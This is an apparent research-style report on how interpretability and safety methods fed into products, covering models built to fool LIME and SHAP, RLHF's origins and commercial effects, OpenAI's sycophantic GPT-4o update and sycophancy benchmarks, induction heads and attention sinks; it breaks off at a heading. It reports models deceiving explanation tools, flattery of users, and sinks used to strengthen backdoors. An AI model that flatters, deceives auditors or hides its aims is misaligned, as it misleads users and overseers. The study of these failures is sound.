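Regulators hope that requiring lenders to give reasons will discourage discrimination, but explanations can look acceptable even when the model discriminates. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely by race or sex, using data on criminal defendants, local crime rates and German borrowers. They examined the models with SHAP and LIME, a tool that fits a simple model around a single decision. In most cases the explanations put harmless factors first. LIME was easier to mislead than SHAP.

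Both tools feed a model altered versions of a real case and record its outputs. A model can behave differently on these artificial cases than on real people, so an explanation that shows no discrimination can't rule it out. Researchers have since looked for defences. *SHLIME* (2025), for example, combines ideas from the two tools.

Slack and colleagues built their models to deceive, but a lender can also discriminate without hiding anything. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). If rent history stands in for race, a notice that gives rent history as the reason is specific, accurate and faithful to the model. The discrimination shows up only when someone compares results across groups.

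US regulation used to support that comparison. Under the "effects test", which NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces to 1977, people could challenge a lending practice for its discriminatory results, even if the lender meant no harm. The CFPB removed the test in April 2026, as its page on the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* explains, and now holds that ECOA doesn't cover such claims. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued in October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. While the new rule stands, exposing discrimination under ECOA depends more on lenders' stated reasons, which are poorly suited to it.

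### How much carried over to large models

Few of the tools carried over to the study of dangerous behaviour in large models, though some reached language models early on. The credit-risk organisation in Bhatt and colleagues' study used a relative of Shapley values to show content moderators which words had led a language model to flag a review. But unlike the inputs to a credit model, most single words in a long prompt have no meaning of their own. A list of influential words is also little help in working out whether a model is deceiving its user. SHAP needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so a lender can meet its legal duty without looking at the activations that probes and sparse autoencoders examine.

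The testing habits seem more useful. Slack and colleagues tested explanation tools on models they knew to be discriminatory, much as safety researchers now build models with known bad behaviour, called model organisms, to see whether their methods detect it. The CFPB's footnote on checking approximations matches the advice of Sharkey and colleagues to test what a probe appears to have found. These practices are sound in both fields, but the resemblance doesn't show that safety researchers learned them from lenders.

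Legal expectations have carried over to language models most clearly, because the duties don't depend on the type of model. A lender that uses a large language model to refuse a loan owes the applicant the same reasons as one that uses a scorecard. A language model can easily write a plausible reason, but that reason may not describe what drove the decision, so its faithfulness is harder to judge. Researchers have begun to examine such explanations. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), for example, evaluates the guidance that language models give people whose requests were denied.

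These laws also give courts and regulators practice in rejecting the argument that a system is too complex or too secret to explain, which could matter if governments later demand explanations of more dangerous behaviour. For now, only people who have received an unfavourable decision have a right to an explanation. A model can hide its aims during testing without making a decision about anyone, so credit law gives companies no reason to look for that behaviour.

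## Training on human feedback: a safety method that became a product

Researchers worried about AI risk helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and companies then found that it made language models easier to sell. In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce more of what people prefer. RLHF was the largest area in Delaney and colleagues' count of company safety papers.

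### Origins in safety research

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a reward, a number that goes up when the system does well. A video game's score is an obvious reward, but most tasks have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A programmer could write a rough formula for success, but the robot might then score highly without doing what anyone wanted. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, linked this problem to concerns that AI systems' objectives would fail to match human values. Even at this early stage their motives were mixed, because they also hoped to use reinforcement learning for many more tasks.

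The researchers showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. A second neural network learned to predict the contractors' choices, and its predictions served as the reward. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which it was unclear how to write a reward formula.

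Paul Christiano later explained his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He wanted to show that it worked so people would move on to a harder problem, supervising AI systems whose work humans can't easily evaluate. His colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger OpenAI team in 2018 to apply the method to language models, and the team finished its first project in 2019. After a follow-up paper made the method look ready for production, some of the team began putting it into products.

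### How the method works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from its earlier model GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is different from doing what a user asks. About 40 contractors therefore wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples in a first step called supervised fine-tuning.

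In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The team used the pairs to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, $r$. The Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of chess ratings, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

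$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

For each pair, training reduces the loss

$$-\log P(\text{preferred answer} \succ \text{other answer}).$$

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. Answer A praises the plan and answer B points out its flaws. The reward model gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 0.2, so it predicts that people will prefer A with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or 69%. If the contractor chooses A, the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the contractor chooses B, the loss is $-\log 0.31 = 1.17$, and training pushes the scores the other way, more than twice as hard. The loss doesn't depend on why the contractor chose an answer, so picking A because it seems correct has the same effect as picking it because it is pleasant.

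In the third step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model is only a rough guide to what people want, and a language model that pursues its scores too far can find answers that score well and are bad. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training maximises the average of

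$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained gives that answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability that the starting model gives it. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. (The team also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training, because RLHF alone made the model worse at some standard language tasks.)

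A small $\beta$ can turn a mild preference among raters into something the model does almost every time. If training reaches the optimum of this expression, it multiplies the odds of one answer over another that scores 0.8 lower by $e^{0.8/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model gives only the praising and critical answers, each half the time. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model praises the plan 69% of the time, which is how often the reward model predicts people will prefer praise. With $\beta = 0.2$, it praises the plan 98% of the time.

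### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the largest version of InstructGPT to GPT-3, which was the same size, 85% of the time. The contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 got a few worked examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

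Some of the gains also made the model safer or more reliable. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, but it was not significantly less biased.

OpenAI's alignment team did this work, largely with prompts from the company's customers. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful. In the final tests they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the team said were what it really cared about. The training data therefore didn't fully reflect the team's priorities. Ouyang and colleagues left the difficult decisions about when a model should refuse to later work.

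ChatGPT followed in late 2022. It reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch, according to a Reuters report quoted in the replies to Christiano's post.

### Did it do more good than harm?

Christiano still defended his early work after ChatGPT came out. He argued that researchers need to build the basic method before they can study how it fails or convince others that the failures matter. More ambitious proposals also depend on learning a reward from costly human judgements. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

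Critics objected that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous AI closer. Christiano had written that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' revenue, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. One critic, baffled to read this just after ChatGPT's success, guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI development as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and that RLHF was mostly responsible. Christiano gave more weight to the chat interface and to the public's surprise at how good language models had already become.

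The two disagreed less once they compared numbers. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2–5% of it. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, highly capable AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, and worried even more that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language model training, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. All these figures are guesses, and the critic's range also includes effects of ChatGPT unrelated to RLHF.

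Commenters looked for products that would help them isolate RLHF's contribution. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with a reward model. Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest, and another commenter noted that the two models' training data might also have differed. The critic pointed instead to Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot known for aggressive replies. Commenters believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the critic considered it commercially unviable. But it repeated itself more than other models trained without RLHF, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

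One commenter guessed that RLHF may do little to improve a model's good answers but much more to prevent bad ones, which companies care a lot about when they decide whether to launch. This guess fits both comparisons. If so, RLHF's commercial value came largely from making models behave better, and the safety benefit is hard to separate from the extra investment.

People also disagree about how much difference the early work made. Christiano was sure that someone would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. The critic replied that when ChatGPT came out, the only other capabilities-focused company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Another commenter argued that if Christiano was right, his work had made no difference. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, as it does in most of science.

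That answer limits both the harm and the benefit to what happened in the time gained. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up methods he had hoped for didn't work on the models of the time. Debate and similar methods turned out to need models about 100 times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF. This weakens his case more than the investment estimates do, because a head start on the harder problems was one of the main benefits he claimed.

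A separate objection is that RLHF hides problems instead of solving them. It trains a model to avoid behaviour that looks bad to a rater, which leaves bad behaviour that looks fine. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, and that developers without it would hide the same problems with cruder fixes. He agreed that progress on RLHF isn't automatically progress on safety.

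### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, a fault that had looked good to the people rating it, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

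The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users or flattered them when it should have corrected them or held back. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about going hungry, and it wrote them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changes to the model's memory of past conversations and to its training data may have contributed.

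A small change in the weights given to reward signals can change which answer training favours. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings put the flattering one two points ahead. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.4 points. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points, and training then reinforces flattery.

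OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly gave good results. Its standard tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users. OpenAI also gave the model to a small group of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. These measures relied on much the same kind of approval as the training had, so they were unlikely to reveal sycophancy.

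Some expert testers did say that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over their impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception as reasons to block a launch even when users like the model. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early.

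The episode supports the critics' worry that RLHF can reward behaviour that only looks good. It also supports Christiano's view that people learn from building the method and watching it fail. OpenAI started testing for sycophancy before launches only after this failure, though by then hundreds of millions of people were using the product.

### Measuring flattery in 2026

Researchers now have several tests for sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues used three existing tests in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026). Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta built another, SycoDrift, in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026).

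| Test | Situation | What counts as sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| SycEval | A user disputes the model's answer to a mathematical or medical question | Abandoning a correct answer for a wrong one |
| Perez opinion test | A user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports | Choosing the position that fits the user's beliefs |
| ELEPHANT | A user asks for personal advice or describes a quarrel | Validating the user, avoiding direct guidance, accepting a doubtful premise, or excusing someone other people judged to be in the wrong |
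| SycoDrift | A user makes a claim that may be false, disputed or impossible to check | Failing to challenge a claim that needs correcting |

The opinion test counts any agreement with the user, although the model might have reached the same view on a disputed question anyway. SycoDrift tries to avoid this problem by labelling the claim first. Another AI model then grades how strongly the response agrees or disagrees, and counts agreement as a failure only if the claim called for a challenge. The grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples.

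These tests have complicated the usual explanation that models flatter people because human raters reward flattery. Yang and colleagues tested three small open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised their sycophancy scores in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples probably matters more than users' preferences.

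That doesn't rule out human feedback as a cause of GPT-4o's flattery, because none of the three models is a commercial chatbot that learns from its users' reactions. Developers also often train models on answers from existing ones, so flattery that one model learned from human feedback could pass to another during supervised fine-tuning.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied the preferences themselves. In Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8% of the time, a gap of 8.6 points. Much of this preference for agreement was harmless, because many of the users' claims were true. But when users made invalid moral claims, the gap rose to 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to study the values of people in five countries, the gap for such claims was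 −2.3 points, meaning raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answers. Preferences for agreement seem to depend a lot on who gives the feedback and what they are asked to judge.

Personalisation, a feature that companies promote, makes inappropriate agreement with users worse. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before their question raised it by about 7 percentage points.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested what users think of a less flattering assistant. They gave one OpenAI model different instructions and had about 400 people discuss policy with it or get its feedback on their emails. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most flattering one. Yet participants found the accurate version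 less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Making the model more flattering than usual didn't significantly raise its ratings, so a company may gain little by adding flattery, but it may make users less satisfied if it removes the flattery already there.

Developers run their own tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists a fixed set of sycophancy prompts and an automated auditor. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes Anthropic's auditing method, in which one AI model plays out about 2,300 simulated sessions with the model under test and another scores the tested model on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralising. Measuring both traits helps show whether a developer has reduced flattery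 simply by making the model disagreeable.

OpenAI also tests for a related harm, emotional reliance among users under 18. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor. The test uses deliberately difficult conversations, so its scores don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

### What paying users reward

Paying users push companies to use RLHF to fix faults that users notice and dislike. They can tell when a model ignores an instruction, insults them or adds invented details to a summary of their own document. InstructGPT improved in these ways, and a company would want such improvements even if it had no interest in AI risk.

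The pressure is weaker when users can't judge the answer. A patient may rate a medical explanation highly because it is clear, without knowing that it is wrong. Christiano wanted further research on training AI to give correct answers that its human supervisors can't easily check, but thumbs-up ratings don't help solve this problem.

Training on human approval can reinforce a fault that users like. Someone who describes a quarrel may rate a response highly because it says they were right, and the other person doesn't get to rate it. In earlier experiments that Naveed and Fain describe, sycophantic AI made people more sure of their own position in such conflicts and less willing to repair the relationship.

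Customers sometimes object to flattery, as they did when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. But that model flattered people so blatantly that they complained within days. If a model flattered them more subtly, they might keep pressing thumbs-up.

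## Interpretability findings used to design better models

RLHF began as safety research and became part of commercial products. Interpretability could do the same if knowing how one model works helps people build a better one. Designers of later models have cited two findings, on how language models continue a repeated pattern and why they give so much weight to the first few words of a text.

### Induction heads

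Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in layers that contain attention heads. For each token, an attention head scores that token and the ones before it for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a kind of head that continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A comes up again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which copies into each position the token that came just before. For the text "red 7 blue 4 red", the result looks like this:

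| Token | red | 7 | blue | 4 | red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the position before | – | red | 7 | blue | 4 |

At the final "red", the induction head gives most of its weight to the position with "red" in the bottom row. The token there is 7, so the model becomes more likely to predict 7. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in training.

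Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic suspected that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads formed early, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. When they disabled these heads in small models, much of the in-context learning disappeared. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational.

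Their stated motive was safety. They hoped that understanding a model's internal structures would help people fix safety problems and anticipate new ones, and they noted that in-context learning makes a model's behaviour after a long input harder to predict. This was dedicated safety work, so any help it gave model designers was a capabilities byproduct.

### Test tasks for H3 and Hyena

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares each token with every earlier token. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State-space models avoid this by keeping a fixed-size running summary, called the state, and updating it at each token. Their computation grows almost in proportion to the length, but early state-space models predicted language less well than transformers.

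Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the missing ability with two small tasks inspired by the work on induction heads. In the induction head task, a model has to recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2". The researchers trained two-layer models on these tasks and measured their accuracy:

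| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues designed H3 to solve these tasks. An H3 layer combines two state-space components with multiplications:

$$Q \odot \text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\bigl(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\bigr).$$

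Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three signals that the layer computes from its input, and $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. The shift component keeps the last few tokens, so the layer can detect that "a" came just before "2". The inner multiplication then passes "2" to the diagonal component, which stores it for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, the outer multiplication retrieves the stored "2". Like the pair of heads in a transformer, the layer uses the previous token to determine what to retrieve.

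The improvement carried over to ordinary text, at least in small models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On web text, H3 scored 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.0 for Gated State Spaces. A hybrid that kept two attention layers scored 19.6, and a larger hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of similar size.

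But Gated State Spaces also improved to 19.8 with some attention layers, even though it failed the induction head task. H3's two attention layers may therefore have supplied much of the ability that H3 was designed to add. Without them, a small H3 model averaged 40.4% on language-understanding tests, compared with 50.8% for a transformer of the same size.

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach with harder tests that used longer sequences and more possible tokens. The paper describes its tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". Its design, Hyena, alternates multiplications with long convolutions, which combine each token with earlier ones using weights that depend on distance. On associative recall with sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%.

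Hyena matched the perplexity of a transformer with about 350 million parameters while using 20% less computing power for training. Its layers ran twice as fast as a highly optimised form of attention at 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000, but were slower on texts shorter than about 4,000 tokens. Poli and colleagues tested only language models with fewer than a billion parameters.

Hyena's speed comes from a long-established way of computing convolutions, not from research on induction heads. That research helped with quality, by giving designers a test they could run with little compute before they trained a full language model. Poli and colleagues found that models ranked in the same order on their small tasks as on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues credit the test, associative recall, to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others, published years before anyone described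 induction heads. Olsson and colleagues mainly gave designers a reason to think that the test mattered for language.

Neither design displaced attention, which OpenAI, DeepSeek and MiniMax have all kept in recent models, but H3 influenced later state-space models. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these models, credits H3 with being the first to close most of the gap with attention. The survey also traces later high-speed software to FlashConv, a program that Fu and colleagues wrote to run H3 efficiently, but FlashConv did not draw on the induction-head findings. H3's remaining weakness was that it updated its state by the same rule for every token. Later designs such as Mamba let the rule depend on the token.

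### Attention sinks

The other finding came from trying to stop long conversations from filling a chatbot's memory. To avoid repeating work, a chatbot stores some numbers for every token it has processed. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that if only the most recent tokens are kept, models predict text far worse as soon as the first few tokens are dropped. Meta's Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020.

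The researchers examined where a smaller Llama-2 model put its attention and found that, beyond the first two layers, its heads gave heavy weight to the first token, whatever it was. They called such tokens attention sinks and traced them to softmax, the formula that turns a head's scores $x_j$ into weights:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}.$$

An attention head's weights have to add up to one, even when no token is relevant. Training therefore leads the head to put its spare weight somewhere harmless. The first tokens suit this purpose because every later token can attend to them.

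Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 5 and three recent tokens scores of 0, 1 and 0. The first token gets 97% of the weight, and the highest-scoring recent token gets about 2%. If the chatbot discards the first token, the same recent token gets 58%, so the head passes on much more information from it.

When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity rose only to 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered far more than their meaning. Their method, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps the first four tokens, along with a moving window of recent ones. It also renumbers the tokens by their place in memory, so position numbers never exceed those used in training. Models using it stayed stable over 4 million tokens.

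StreamingLLM was up to 22.2 times as fast per token as the only earlier method that gave acceptable results, which reprocessed the whole window of recent tokens for every new token. Simply dropping old tokens was also fast, but Llama-2-70B-Chat then answered only 0.12% of a continuous stream of easy science questions correctly, compared with 91.37% with StreamingLLM. StreamingLLM doesn't help a model remember more, however. If a user mentions an allergy in the morning and asks for a recipe that evening, the allergy may have dropped out of the window.

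Researchers developed StreamingLLM by looking inside a model, and it made the model more useful, though their goal was to fix a product problem rather than to reduce risk. NVIDIA, Intel and Hugging Face added it to their software for running language models.

### Building sinks into new models

Xiao and colleagues also suggested training models with a dedicated sink. They mentioned an alternative that Evan Miller had proposed earlier in 2023, which adds 1 to the bottom of the softmax formula so that the weights no longer have to add up to one. In August 2025, OpenAI used a variation on this idea in gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head learns its own number $b$ during training:

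$$w_j = \frac{e^{x_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{x_k}}.$$

With $b = 5$, the three recent tokens in the example keep their small weights even without the first token, so the head can ignore everything. OpenAI cites Miller as well as Xiao and colleagues, but the model card doesn't measure how much the change helped. The Chinese company DeepSeek adopted the same formula for a model that handles a million tokens, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits OpenAI and Xiao and colleagues.

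Another Chinese company, MiniMax, tried the formula and decided against it. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the formula brought no clear or consistent improvement and that some heads still used the first token as a sink. MiniMax had also forced early versions of its model to keep the first block of text available, but dropped that rule after finding that the model learned to select the block by itself. The formula may not fully replace natural sinks in gpt-oss either. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) hypothesizes that gpt-oss still relies on unusually large activations at the first token.

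Alibaba's Qwen team removed most sinks in a different way. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 30 ways of adding gates to attention. A gate is a multiplier between 0 and 1 that the model computes for each token. The best design applied the gate to each head's output, where a value near 0 suppresses the output, so the head has little need for a sink. This design also made training more stable and slowed the model by less than 2%.

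The experiments help separate the benefit of the gate from the benefit of removing the sink:

| Version of the 15-billion-parameter model | Perplexity | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| Separate gates for each head | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| Gates shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% |
| Gates that can't go below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% |

Shared gates produced 85% of the improvement in perplexity while leaving much of the sink in place. Gates that couldn't close produced almost half of it and left the sink nearly intact. Most of the improvement therefore had a cause other than removing the sink, and Qiu and colleagues point to the extra flexibility that gates give the attention calculation.

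Removing sinks may matter more for long texts. Qiu and colleagues extended the context limit of smaller models from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. On a long-text test at 128,000 tokens, the gated model then scored 58.8 and the ordinary one scored 31.7. Before the extension, their scores at 32,000 tokens were almost equal. The team suspects that sinks adapt poorly to the change, but has no rigorous explanation.

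Research on sinks contributed little to the gate's design. Gates have been common in neural networks for decades, and the team began studying sinks while working out why its best gate worked. The closest earlier work, from 2023, used gates to remove extreme activations so that models could run with lower-precision numbers.

### Did interpretability make the difference?

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* cited Hyena as a sign that interpretability advances capabilities. The commenter who denied in 2024 that interpretability had yet made any major counterfactual contribution replied that a paper introducing a technique is weak evidence that the technique is any good. The commenter also expected most substitutes for attention that use less compute to disappoint. Hyena's later history fits that view.

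Another participant thought Chris Olah's research had shaped how many people think about neural networks, but that its influence was diffuse. They compared it to a good linear algebra textbook, which improves machine learning research even though nobody can point to a particular result. The sceptic asked for an example and thought the most important intuitions had come from elsewhere.

H3 is a reasonable example of diffuse influence, since its designers took an idea about which abilities to test from Olsson and colleagues. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is stronger in one respect, because gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 are large models with a component that their developers trace partly to research on attention sinks. But it still does not show a major counterfactual contribution, because Miller had already proposed a similar formula, nobody has shown a large benefit from the version in gpt-oss,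 and MiniMax found none.

Researchers have often made use of a phenomenon before understanding it. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 200 studies in *Attention Sink in Transformers* and found that researchers began exploiting sinks in 2023, explaining them in 2024 and redesigning models to remove them in 2025. The redesigns could draw on the explanations, but Qwen's team still found its best gate by trying many and then studying the one that worked best. The sceptic expected interpretability to become more useful to designers as it improved, but wasn't sure it would ever beat working on capabilities directly.

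Better explanations don't always lead to better designs. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a simplified transformer, training towards an induction head stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible parameters. In the paper's experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the head's appearance. This account is much more exact than the one designers had in 2022, but it doesn't show them how to build a more capable model.

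### Would capability gains be bad?

Some people worried about AI catastrophe think interpretability research does harm when it helps developers train more powerful models but doesn't help them control what those models try to do. Publishing the research lets every developer use it to train stronger models. Keeping it secret prevents that but also keeps other developers from using it for safety.

Hyena and the Qwen gate are examples of the danger described, since they improve performance or efficiency without offering a new way to control a model's aims. But interpretability added little to either, so it can't have done much harm through them. The findings can also be used in safety research. *Surgery* (2026) uses attention sinks to limit the damage when someone retrains a model on harmful data. It also notes that other researchers have used sinks to strengthen backdoors, which are hidden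 triggers for bad behaviour.

The opposing argument is that safety may depend on interpretability being profitable. Developers choose designs that perform well, and they will give up interpretability for a small gain elsewhere if it adds nothing to a model's value. For example, a model might work slightly better if it reasoned entirely in its activations instead of in text that people can read. Developers would probably make that change unless readable reasoning was worth something to them.

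This argument holds only if the interpretable model itself is worth more, and most of the designs here don't meet that condition. Researchers studied one model and used what they learned to make another faster or more accurate, but not easier to understand. If Hyena had replaced attention, researchers would have had to work out from scratch how Hyena layers retrieve earlier tokens. Qwen's gate comes closer because it reduces attention sinks, which Su and colleagues say make models harder to interpret, though anyone studying a gated model also has to account for the gates. Customers had no reason to care whether these designs were easier to understand, but a lender that must explain its refusals has a reason to pay more for a model it can understand.

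## Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability

Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up, studies the insides of other organisations' AI models and sells tools for doing so. Its history gives some idea of which kinds of interpretability people will pay for, but the evidence is imperfect because the company's motives are mixed. It describes its mission as building "the next generation of safe and powerful AI", so some of its work is a byproduct of commerce and some is closer to dedicated safety work.

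### From Ember to Silico

Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, says Goodfire was founded in 2024. Eric Ho, the chief executive, and Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer, came from an AI recruiting company. Tom McGrath, the chief scientist, had started DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Goodfire raised $7 million in its first year. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders.

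Goodfire released its first platform, Ember, in December 2024. Customers could use it to look at the features inside a language model and strengthen or weaken them to change the model's behaviour. Doing this could also make a model more dangerous, so Goodfire first removed features connected with malicious behaviour or harmful content. Safety researchers could apply for access to the removed features.

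In April 2025 the company raised another $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* quotes two of the investors. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures wanted to help businesses understand and control their AI systems. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic also invested, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable, which he considered essential to developing powerful AI responsibly.

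The next round, in February 2026, raised $150 million and valued the company at $1.25 billion. By then Goodfire was offering a "model design environment", a platform for studying a model, changing its behaviour and monitoring it in use. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* divides the business into scientific discovery and "intentional design", which includes using interpretability to guide training. The company's more recent product is Silico.

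Glein, Tu and Sirenko, of the investment firm DFJ Growth, give medical research and tuning models for financial services as examples of Goodfire's value. They have a stake in making the company sound useful, but their choice of examples is still informative because neither involves catching a model that deceives people. A valuation also reflects what investors expect customers to pay in future, so it is weaker evidence of demand than sales would be.

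### Reading a model of Alzheimer's disease

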